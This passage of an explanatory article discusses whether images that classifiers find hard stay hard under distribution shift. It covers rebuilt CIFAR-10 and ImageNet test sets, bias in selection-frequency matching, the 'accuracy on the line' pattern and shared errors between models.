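# Hard images under distribution shift: whether what image classifiers find hard stays hard on new data

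## What it means for an image to stay hard under distribution shift

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" and "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Training changes the network's internal numbers step by step until its answers match the labels on a large collection of example pictures, called the training data. Researchers then run the finished classifier, or model, on a test set, which is a collection of labelled pictures not used in training. Accuracy is the share of those pictures that the model names correctly.

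A test set is useful because it stands in for pictures the model has not seen. As Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) explain in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, this assumes that the test pictures and future pictures come from the same distribution, which in practice means the same source and selection procedure. If that holds, 10,000 test pictures are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within about one percentage point. Pictures that share their source and selection procedure with the training data are in-distribution (ID). Pictures of the same classes from another source or procedure are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the change from ID to OOD is a distribution shift. In *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) define a shift as any difference between P_tr(X, Y) and P_te(X, Y), the joint distributions of pictures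 X and labels Y in training and testing. They add that no model can handle test data that bear no resemblance to its training data. Because the definition is so wide, any claim about performance under shift should specify which shifts it covers.

Models usually lose accuracy under a shift, but the size of the loss doesn't show which images account for it. Two models that both score 70% may miss the same 30 images in every hundred, or 30 different ones. If most models miss the same images, and the shifted test set contains more images of that kind, then part of the accuracy loss comes from a harder test rather than a failure to adapt.

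### The datasets

Much of the research starts from two image collections, CIFAR-10 and the far larger ImageNet. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), ImageNet's makers queried several search engines with the name of each class and then asked crowd workers to check the results. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly ImageNet contest that began in 2010 and drew more than fifty institutions.

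Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, group distribution shifts by how they arise. Researchers may rebuild a test set using the original procedure, use another benchmark with the same classes, or alter existing images by computer. A shift can also come from a change in the world, as when a wildlife camera stands in a new place. CIFAR-10.2 (Lu, Nott and colleagues, *CIFAR 10.2*) is a rebuilt set that comes with its own training images. CINIC-10 (Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues, 2018, *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*) is a separate benchmark with the same classes as CIFAR-10, but its test portion includes the whole CIFAR-10 test set and another 10,000 images from the CIFAR-10 training set. Anyone who wants only out-of-distribution images has to remove those first.

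For ImageNet models the shifts are more varied. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) added fog, blur, noise and other corruptions to the original pictures, making 75 corrupted versions of each. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected the paintings, toys and cartoons that ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out. *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this shift with a photograph of a king penguin next to a cartoon penguin and a cheeseburger next to a toy one. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had crowd workers pose objects in their own homes, with the background, rotation and viewpoint chosen at random. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) gathered ordinary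 photographs that a standard network misclassified.

| Dataset | Origin | Kind of shift | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 small pictures in 10 classes, from the Tiny Images collection | None: usual training data and ID test set | Krizhevsky |
| CIFAR-10.1 | About 2,000 new pictures from Tiny Images | Rebuilt test set | Recht and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 10,000 training and 2,000 test pictures from Tiny Images | Rebuilt dataset | Lu and colleagues |
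| CINIC-10 | CIFAR-10 plus 210,000 shrunken ImageNet pictures | Same classes, another source | Darlow and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Over a million web pictures in 1,000 classes | None: usual training data and ID test set | Russakovsky and colleagues |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 new pictures from the photo site Flickr | Rebuilt test set | Recht and colleagues |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 web photographs in 200 ImageNet classes | Deliberate choice of pictures that fool a model | Hendrycks and colleagues |
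| ImageNet-R | 30,000 artistic renditions in 200 ImageNet classes | Change of style | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet validation pictures with 15 kinds of damage at 5 strengths | Alteration of the same pictures | Hendrycks and Dietterich |
| ObjectNet | 50,000 new photographs in 313 classes, 113 of them shared with ImageNet | Random background, rotation and viewpoint | Barbu and colleagues |

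The column on shifts applies to models trained only on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, but many later models were trained on other data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* uses the example of CLIP, which learns from web images. Web-scale training data already contain images in many styles, including renditions, so a good score on ImageNet-R no longer shows that a model can handle something new. To make the test meaningful again, the researchers built a training set of only natural images.

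### Counting the models that fail

The simplest measure of an image's difficulty is the share of models in a collection of trained models, known as a testbed, that misclassify it. An image is hard relative to that testbed if the share is more than one half. Other measures, such as scores computed from a model's uncertainty, refine this idea. Here is an invented example with five images and four models.

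| Picture | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Share of models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane in a blue sky | right | right | right | right | 0% |
| Dog on a sofa | right | right | right | wrong | 25% |
| Truck in fog | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
| Bird in black and white | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 75% |
| Airplane floating on water | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 75% |
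| Accuracy of the model | 80% | 60% | 40% | 40% | Mean share: 45% |

The bird and the floating airplane are hard, but the truck falls just short because exactly half of the models misclassify it. The mean share in the last column, 45%, is also the average error rate of the four models. The two figures match on any testbed because both are computed from the same wrong answers.

Which pictures count as hard also depends on the models in the testbed. With only A and B, the floating airplane is the one hard picture, while with only C and D, the truck and the bird are hard and the floating airplane is not. Real testbeds differ at least as much as this. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, some of them old methods such as nearest neighbours, while Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, used 40 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies from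 63.1% to 88.9%. A testbed with ten near-copies of one network in effect counts that network ten times. The training data matter too. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, treat difficulty as depending jointly on the training set and the model. A list of hard images from 2019 therefore shows what was hard for the networks of that time, and the images need to be tested again to find out whether they are hard for the models of 2026.

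Among thousands of images, there will also be some that a majority of models misclassify partly by chance, and these will look easier when other models are tested on them. Li faced the same problem when searching for the backgrounds that hurt classifiers most, and addressed it by using half of the classifiers to select the backgrounds and the other half to measure their effect.

People can often recognise images that models find hard. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) examined the new images in CIFAR-10.1 that most of its models got wrong and found that people could recognise all of them. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that people do about as well on ImageNetV2 as on ImageNet. The gap between people and models is widest on ImageNet-A, where Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy at roughly 90% and the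 accuracy of DenseNet-121, a network of the period, at about 2%.

### Three claims about staying hard

"Hard images stay hard" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them easily passes for evidence for another.

Staying hard can mean that the same picture is still hard after someone alters it. ImageNet-C suits this test because each corrupted picture has a clean original. One can rank the clean pictures by the share of models that misclassify them, rank the foggy versions the same way, and compare the two rankings. The claim that difficulty persists gains support if the rankings largely match, and loses support if fog makes both easy and hard pictures harder and changes their order. Counting only the pictures that most models miss both times is weak evidence, because fog seldom makes a picture easier to classify. In a video experiment in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across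 Time?* (2019), researchers replaced frames with whichever neighbouring frame the most models missed, and accuracy fell substantially. Neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so a slight change can evidently make an easy picture hard for many models at once. But the researchers deliberately chose the worst neighbours, so their result is better evidence of how unstable difficulty can be than of how unstable it usually is.

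A different claim is about kinds of picture: whatever makes pictures hard in one test set, such as an odd pose or a missing wing, also makes them hard in another, and shifted test sets hold more of them. No single picture crosses the shift here. As *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) puts the distinction, artificial shifts show a model altered versions of pictures it has already classified, and natural shifts show it unaltered pictures that are new. Şimşek and colleagues express the claim as a mixture. Suppose every test set blends the same groups of pictures, and group i makes up a proportion α_i of the ID set and β_i of the OOD set. If a model has accuracy a_i on group i in both places, then

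ID accuracy − OOD accuracy = Σ (α_i − β_i) a_i.

Suppose a model classifies 95% of easy images and 40% of hard ones correctly. It scores 89.5% on a test set where 10% of the images are hard, and 78.5% on one where 30% are. Its overall accuracy falls by 11 points, although its accuracy on each group is unchanged.

Stable accuracy within each group as the proportions change would support the mixture account, and a large fall within the easy group would count against it. The groups must be defined by some measure other than the models' failures on the new test set. The share of models that get an image wrong, averaged over the test set, always equals the testbed's average error rate, so calling a test set with lower accuracy "harder" in this sense only restates the drop. Şimşek and colleagues avoid this circularity with a difficulty score that uses no labels. On three shifted relatives of CIFAR-10,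 they found that error rates among low-scoring images were close to the in-distribution rates and that most of the extra errors were among high-scoring images. They concede that the mixture account leaves out losses from wrong labels and from misleading cues tied to a single class.

The strongest claim is that models agree on which pictures are harder than others, and that this agreement survives the shift. A more accurate model would then get right nearly everything a less accurate one does, plus some other pictures. In the invented table, models A, B and C fit this pattern, but model D does not, because it recognises the floating airplane that all the better models miss. If the claim is true, such exceptions should be rare on both ID and OOD pictures, and pairs of models that agree before the shift should still agree after it. Recht and colleagues sketched what full agreement might look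 like, with one difficulty number for each picture and one skill number for each model, but they did not present this as the true explanation.

Accuracies alone cannot establish a shared order of difficulty, since two models may keep their places in a ranking while misclassifying quite different images, but they can provide evidence against one. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95% on the new hospital's samples. If a single order of difficulty applied to both sets of samples, models that did equally well on one should have done about equally well on the other.

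None of the three claims implies the others. Fog could make every image harder by the same amount, which would preserve their difficulty order without adding any new kind of image. A rebuilt test set could contain more cluttered scenes, while two families of models misclassify different ones.

### The rival explanation

A shift can also make models fail on images that are not hard in themselves. A spurious correlation is a cue that goes with a class in the training data but does not define it, as green pasture goes with cows. A model that relies on the pasture may miss a clear cow on a beach. Hendrycks and colleagues saw classifiers tie hummingbird feeders to hummingbirds and snow to shovels, and Barbu and colleagues attribute the 40–45% drop on ObjectNet to the removal of such cues. Şimşek and colleagues found airplanes over the sea that their networks confidently agreed were ships. Such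 agreement makes it difficult to tell hard images from misleading cues by counting failures, because if most models have learned the same cue, most will miss the same clear picture, and it will be counted as hard. A better test changes the cue and keeps the object the same. Li pasted objects from photographs onto new backgrounds and compared random pairings of object and background with the pairing that had proved hardest for other classifiers. Across 14 classifiers that pasting by itself barely affected, mean accuracy on new photographs was 50.3% with random pairings and 43.7% with the hardest one. The objects were the same in both cases, so the 6.6-point difference comes from how they were paired with backgrounds. Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of it.

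## Rebuilt test sets and the accuracy drop on slightly harder images

Rebuilding a test set by its original procedure produces about the mildest distribution shift researchers can arrange. Recht and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to find out whether almost ten years of competition on the same test images had produced models that were good at recognising objects in general or only in those images.

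### Repeating the original procedure

CIFAR-10's creators chose its pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under search keywords. The keywords matter because a single class can include very different things. The most common keyword among CIFAR-10's airplanes is "stealth bomber". Recht and colleagues traced each CIFAR-10 picture back to its keyword, took the 25 most common keywords in every class, and collected unused pictures under those keywords in the same proportions. One researcher acted as the original student annotators had and chose about 9,000 candidates, and another removed those that seemed unclear. After discarding near-copies of CIFAR-10 pictures, they kept about 2,000. They ran no classifier on the new pictures until the set was complete, so the models' failures could not influence the choice.

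To build ImageNetV2, a new test set for ImageNet, researchers gathered Flickr photographs from roughly the same years as the originals and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures with the name of a class and selected the pictures that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained pictures from the original ImageNet test set (strictly its validation set, which most researchers use for testing), so these received selection frequencies too. For each class, the researchers then drew ten new pictures whose selection frequencies followed the same distribution as the originals'. These 10,000 pictures are the standard version of ImageNetV2.

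Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 27 → 27 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 → 31 |
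| ImageNet: PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

The ranking of the models hardly changed, even though the testbed ran from methods older than modern neural networks to the best models of 2018. A straight line also predicted the new accuracy well from the old one:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7 points

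ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

Both slopes are greater than 1, so a lead of one point on the original test set became a lead of more than one point on the new set.

Whether better models are also more robust depends on how one measures the decline in performance. If a new test set doubled every model's error rate, the slope of new accuracy against original accuracy would be exactly 2, and the best models would lose the fewest percentage points simply because they had the fewest errors to double. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, an earlier study by the same group, shows that several of the better models did worse when the decline is measured as a relative increase in error. Error rates rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.3 for simpler networks such as VGG and by a factor of about 3 for some of the more accurate ones.

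### Overfitting, chance or a changed distribution

To separate the possible causes, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. Let S be the original test set and S′ the new one, and let D and D′ be the distributions they come from. If L is a model's error rate, then

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The adaptivity gap, L_S − L_D, arises when researchers try many designs and keep those that score well on S, which makes their scores on S too high. The distribution gap, L_D − L_D′, comes from any systematic difference between the two ways of collecting pictures. The remaining term, L_D′ − L_S′, is the generalisation gap, which comes from chance in which pictures ended up in the new set. Chance can't explain the drop on ImageNet, because with 10,000 pictures even a 99.99% confidence interval extends no more than two points either way.

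That leaves adaptivity and distribution, and separating them requires comparing the scores of many models. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test set. If that tuning had inflated their scores, they should have gained little on new pictures, and the line relating new accuracy to original accuracy should have flattened. Instead, they gained more on the new pictures than on the original ones. On CIFAR-10, a later network called Shake-Shake beat VGG by about four points on the original pictures (97.1% to 93.0%) and about eight on the new ones (93.0% to 84.9%).

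A slope above 1 doesn't rule out every kind of overfitting. Recht and colleagues point out that tuning might have inflated all scores by a similar amount, which would lower the whole line without reducing its slope. In a follow-up check, they shuffled most of CIFAR-10's training pictures together with its test pictures, retrained three networks on the mixture, and tested them on the training pictures they had held back. A network tuned to the quirks of the official test set should do worse on other CIFAR-10 pictures. VGG scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on five such splits, against 93.6% on the official test set. At least for these three networks, overfitting probably didn't inflate scores by a constant amount.

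Other explanations accounted for little of the drop. About 800 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images are near-copies of training images, and most models get nearly all of them right, but removing them would lower a typical network's score by only 0.6 points. Retuning a VGG network's training settings raised its accuracy on the new set from 85.3% to 85.8%. Recht and colleagues concluded that the distribution gap was the main cause, and suspected that it came from small differences in how people had judged the images.

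### Selection frequency and accuracy

ImageNetV2 made it possible to test that suspicion, because Recht and colleagues assembled two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, each with its own rule for using the workers' judgements. Threshold0.7 takes ten pictures per class at random from those that at least 70% of workers selected. TopImages takes the ten in each class with the highest selection frequency. The researchers also checked all three sets by hand and removed mislabelled pictures.

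| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency (the standard ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The spread of about 14 points is as large as the whole range of accuracies among the convolutional networks in the testbed that came after AlexNet (2012). The three sets differed only in how readily people had matched a picture to its class name, so a detail of data cleaning that few benchmark users would look at changed accuracy by as much as years of progress in model design.

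This is good evidence that pictures fewer people select are also harder for models. On the mixture account, a shifted test set holds the same kinds of pictures in different proportions. One requirement of that account is a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models' own failures, and how often people select a picture meets it. The evidence doesn't identify what makes the pictures hard, though Recht and colleagues mention object size, unusual poses and photo filters as possible causes.

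The figures also pose a problem for this explanation. The original ImageNet images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, slightly below the matched set's 0.73. If selection frequency tracks difficulty, models should have done about equally well on both sets, but their accuracy was almost 12 points lower on the matched set.

### A flaw in the matching

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the two sets were less well matched than they appeared. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people in general would select a picture. These estimates are right on average, but matching two collections on them introduces an error when one collection is better to begin with.

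Suppose, for example, that there are only two kinds of picture: clear ones, which 90% of people would select, and doubtful ones, which 60% would select. Suppose also that 800 of every 1,000 ImageNet pictures are clear, because ImageNet has already been cleaned once, but only 200 of every 1,000 raw Flickr candidates are. Ten workers judge each picture, and the researchers match ImageNet pictures that eight workers selected with Flickr pictures that also got eight votes. A clear picture has about a 19% chance of getting exactly eight votes, and a doubtful one about 12%.

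| | ImageNet | Flickr candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures with eight votes | 155 | 39 |
| Doubtful pictures with eight votes | 24 | 97 |
| Share of clear pictures among those with eight votes | 87% | 29% |
| Average share of all people who would select them | 86% | 69% |

Both groups have an observed frequency of exactly 0.8, but most of the ImageNet pictures are clear ones whose frequency came out slightly low by chance, and most of the Flickr pictures are doubtful ones whose frequency came out slightly high. A model that gets 85% of clear pictures and 55% of doubtful ones right would score 81% on the ImageNet group and 64% on the Flickr group, a 17-point drop caused entirely by the matching.

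More workers reduce the error but never quite remove it. In a simple model, Engstrom and colleagues describe the true frequencies in the Flickr pool by a beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. ImageNet's frequencies follow a similar curve shifted upwards. With n workers per picture, the matched set is then a blend:

n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet's distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr's distribution.

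With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the blend still follows the raw Flickr distribution, compared with 9% with 40 workers.

Averaging the original votes again cannot reveal the error, because the researchers had used those votes to choose the pictures. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to picking out fair coins that have landed heads ten times in a row. Only new flips will show that the coins are fair. They therefore collected 40 new judgements per picture from better-paid workers with good approval records. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the ImageNet pictures and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas ImageNetV2 had been two points higher in the original votes.

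The change of workers might have affected these figures, so they also reanalyzed the raw votes from the original study. When they repeated the matching with five workers per picture, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise was responsible. When they chose pictures using some workers' votes and checked them using other workers' votes, the votes used for choosing overstated the true frequencies by two to three points.

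To find out how much of the drop this explains, they estimated the accuracy each model would have had if the matching had worked. They took a model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 pictures at each level of selection frequency and averaged the results, weighting each level by its share of ImageNet. Using the 40 new votes without correction, the drop shrinks from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes still give a noisy estimate, and a standard statistical correction for that noise brings the drop to 4.6 points. Their most detailed method, which models the true frequencies directly, leaves a drop of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

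Roughly 8 of the 11.7 points come from a larger share of pictures that people select less readily. This considerably strengthens the "harder images" reading. It also supports the mixture account, with groups defined by people's selections. Because the new set was measurably harder, the result weakens the more alarming conclusion that classifiers lose 12 points on pictures practically indistinguishable from those in the old test set. The remaining 3.6 points may still shrink, because the correction ignores differences between strict and lenient workers. They could also reflect a real difference between the photographs, or some overfitting.

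The correction also weakens one argument against overfitting. It lowers the ImageNet slope from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, so the slope no longer clearly exceeds 1. The corrected results still show no sign of the flattening that severe overfitting would cause. But the remaining drop is small and about the same for every model, which is the pattern Recht and colleagues said they could not rule out. The correction does not affect the CIFAR-10 result, since nobody matched those images by selection frequency and the slope there was much steeper.

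### Accuracy on the line

The linear relation between old and new accuracy still held after the correction, and it also appears outside rebuilt test sets. Miller and colleagues tested other datasets and a far wider range of models, and found that across many models, out-of-distribution accuracy is close to a linear function of in-distribution accuracy after rescaling. They named this pattern "accuracy on the line".

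The rescaling is needed because accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a straight line must stop fitting near the top. The CIFAR-10 formula given earlier already predicts 93.6% for the best model, which scored 95.5%. Miller and colleagues plotted accuracies on the probit scale, which passes each accuracy through the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2, so the step from 84% to 97.7% is about as large as the step from 50% to 84%. Recht and colleagues had found that this scale suited their ImageNet results too, and showed that their sketch of skill and difficulty numbers would produce a straight line on it.

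Miller and colleagues measured the fit by R², which equals 1 when every model lies exactly on the line.

| Training data → test data | Kind of shift | R² on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.2 | Rebuilt test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet → ImageNetV2 | Rebuilt test set | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 → CINIC-10 | Another source | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 → the same pictures with fog | Alteration by computer | 0.990 |
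| Satellite images, 2002–2013 → 2016–2018 | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras → cameras in new places, pretrained models | New locations | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras → cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | New locations | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 → the same pictures with Gaussian noise | Alteration by computer | 0.44 |

For CIFAR-10.2, the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and new test sets holds for more than 1,000 models, including both nearest-neighbour methods and modern networks. Changing a network's size, stopping its training early or giving it as little as 1% of the training images changed its accuracy on both test sets but kept it on the same line. Recht and colleagues also tested a network trained to resist deliberate, barely visible tampering with images, and its accuracy on their new test set was almost exactly what its accuracy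 on the original predicted.

How well clean accuracy predicts noisy accuracy depends on the form of the noise. Gaussian noise changes each pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. When Miller and colleagues used noise with the same pixel correlations as CIFAR-10's pictures, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The linear relation failed more completely on the tumour samples from a new hospital. Accuracies there still varied widely after averaging each model over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the pictures) reduced the spread but did not remove it. Miller and colleagues also report a weaker relation on the wildlife photographs when they divided the pictures differently between training and testing.

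Where the linear trend holds, it is consistent with the idea that all models share one scale of difficulty and that the shift moves every picture along it. The trend does not prove this, because models with the same accuracy can still miss different pictures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) warns that a strong overall correlation can hide failures that are caused by misleading cues and visible only in parts of the test set.

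### Harder or merely different

Selection frequency explains much of the accuracy drop on ImageNet, but CIFAR-10.1 has no such measure, so its drop needs a different test. The new images could be harder for any model, whatever its training data, or they could differ from the training images without being harder in themselves, in which case a model trained on images like them would handle them well.

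If the new pictures are merely different from the originals and not harder, adding some of them to the training data should improve accuracy on the rest. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, the researchers added 1,010 of the new pictures to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, retrained a VGG network and tested it on the other 1,011. The network scored 85.06% and 85.36% in two runs with different random halves, against 84.9% without the extra pictures. Recht and colleagues later trained networks to tell new pictures from original ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

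Both results support the explanation that the new images are harder, but neither is strong evidence. The added pictures made up only 2% of the training data, and with 1,011 test pictures the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so a modest benefit from adding them could have gone unnoticed. The networks trained to tell the two sets apart had only 3,200 examples to learn from, and Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may have been unable to learn the difference.

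"Harder or Different?", a 2020 paper by Lu and colleagues, introduced CIFAR-10.2, which has its own training images. Researchers can therefore train models on either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-10.2 and test them on both, a comparison that CIFAR-10.1 is too small for. If the new images are merely different, models trained on them should do better on the new test set than on the old one. If the new images are harder, models should do worse on the new test set whichever training set they used.

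Miller and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet rather than on either CIFAR dataset. They restricted the networks' answers to the CIFAR-10 classes and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 without further training, a form of zero-shot classification. If the drop came only from learning CIFAR-10's peculiarities, these networks should have scored the same on both sets. The gap was smaller than for networks trained on CIFAR-10, but they still did worse on CIFAR-10.2. Miller and colleagues conclude that the drop comes partly from bias created by training on CIFAR-10 and partly from harder images, and they report that this agrees with Lu and colleagues' findings.

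Evidence from single neurons suggests that the accuracy drop comes mainly from harder pictures. *Deephys* (2023), which presents a tool for examining what individual units in a network respond to, found that units responded to nearly the same features, such as dogs or planes, in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2. It attributes the drop of about ten points on CIFAR-10.2 to many difficult and mislabelled pictures. Wrong labels complicate the whole comparison because they lower every model's score without making any object harder to recognise. They are a less likely explanation for the drop on CIFAR-10.1, since people did about as well on its hardest pictures as on CIFAR-10's.

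The balance between the two causes can vary. *Harder or Different?* (2024), a study of programs that detect computer-generated speech, found that both causes contributed to the decline on one newer benchmark, but that the decline on another came almost entirely from recordings that were different rather than harder.

The image results here all come from models of 2023 or earlier, most of them from before 2021, so they do not show how large the gap is for 2026 classifiers. Pretraining had mixed effects even in those earlier models. Networks that Miller and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored higher on both test sets but stayed on the old line, while two CLIP models, used without fine-tuning, lay slightly above it. The rebuilt test sets have been public since 2018 and 2019, and their pictures came from the web, so newer models trained on web-scale data may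 have seen some of them. A small gap for such a model would be evidence of progress only after a check for overlap with its training data.

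## Errors that different models share

Accuracy on the line concerns how many images each model classifies correctly, not which ones. Testing whether images have the same order of difficulty for different models therefore requires comparing the models' answers image by image.

### Agreement, error consistency and dominance

Suppose that models A and B are each right on 80% of a test set, in this pattern:

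| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 75% | 5% |
| A wrong | 5% | 15% |

The models agree on 90% of the pictures. Agreeing here means that both are right or both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. A figure of 90% sounds high, but accurate models often agree by chance. If A and B, with accuracies p_A and p_B, made their errors independently, their expected agreement would be

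p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this level. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measure it with Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that social scientists use to compare two people's judgements:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69.

A kappa of 0 means that the models agree no more than expected by chance, and a kappa of 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same pictures. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) shows that kappa also equals twice the covariance between the two records of right and wrong answers, divided by 1 minus the expected agreement. In the example, the covariance is 0.75 − 0.64 = 0.11, so kappa is again 0.22/0.32. Kappa is therefore high when the same pictures are difficult for both models.

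Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, use a different measure, the dominance probability. This is the share of pictures that the less accurate of two models gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. In the example it is 0.05 whichever model one treats as the better, since they are tied. It is related to agreement by a simple formula:

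agreement = 1 − difference in accuracy − 2 × dominance probability.

A dominance probability of zero means that the better model correctly classifies every image the worse one does. For a pair of models, this is the strongest form of the claim that hard images stay hard.

Kappa and dominance can lead to different conclusions when the models differ in accuracy. Suppose one model scores 90%, another scores 60%, and the better one gets right everything the worse one does. The dominance probability is zero, but the models are both right or both wrong on only 70% of the pictures, against 58% expected by chance, so kappa is just 0.29. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model's kappa with human observers has to fall towards zero as its accuracy on shifted images nears 100%. A low kappa between a strong recent model and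 a weak old one is therefore poor evidence that they find different pictures hard.

Dominance probability has the opposite weakness, because it is small for any pair of very accurate models. For two models at 98% accuracy, it would be only about 0.02 even if their errors were independent. It should therefore be compared with the value expected by chance, which is the accuracy of the worse model multiplied by the error rate of the better one.

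### Shared errors on the original test sets

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models from a testbed assembled by Recht and colleagues. Averaged over all 2,145 pairs, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. The researchers wanted to explain why years of reusing the same test set had caused so little overfitting. If a new model mostly fails on the same images as its predecessors, its score gives its designers little new information about the test set, so they have less opportunity to overfit to it.

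Agreement was even higher on CIFAR-10, but mostly because accuracy was higher too. Mania and colleagues took 20 networks from an automated search over network designs and found a mean accuracy of 96.8% and a mean agreement of 97.5%. At that accuracy, independent errors would give an agreement of 93.8%. Kappa calculated from these averages is about 0.6, the same as for the ImageNet models.

Mania and Sra calculated dominance probabilities for pairs of the same 66 ImageNet models. A dominance probability is the chance that the less accurate model classifies an image correctly and the more accurate one doesn't. All were below 0.09, and 76% were below 0.05. Two models with independent errors and the testbed's average accuracy of 75.6% would have a dominance probability of about 0.18. Among 30 CIFAR-10 models, all the probabilities were below 0.08 and most were no higher than 0.04. The more accurate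 model in a pair therefore correctly classifies most of the images that the other does, and Mania and Sra use this in a mathematical explanation of accuracy on the line. There are still many exceptions, since a dominance probability of 0.05 amounts to 2,500 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images.

These testbeds used existing models that differed in many ways at once. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) ran a more controlled experiment in *Trivial or Impossible*. They trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on ImageNet, then trained variants with, in most cases, only one change each. The changes included the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the network during training), the learning rate, the random starting values, the order of the training pictures and the architecture. Every variant reached an accuracy between about 66% and 71%, so differences in accuracy could hardly affect kappa.

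Kappa with the original network was around 0.7 whatever the researchers changed. Replacing ResNet-18 with DenseNet-121 made about as little difference as allowing small random rounding effects from the graphics cards. The result also held when the original network was DenseNet-121 or the older VGG-11.

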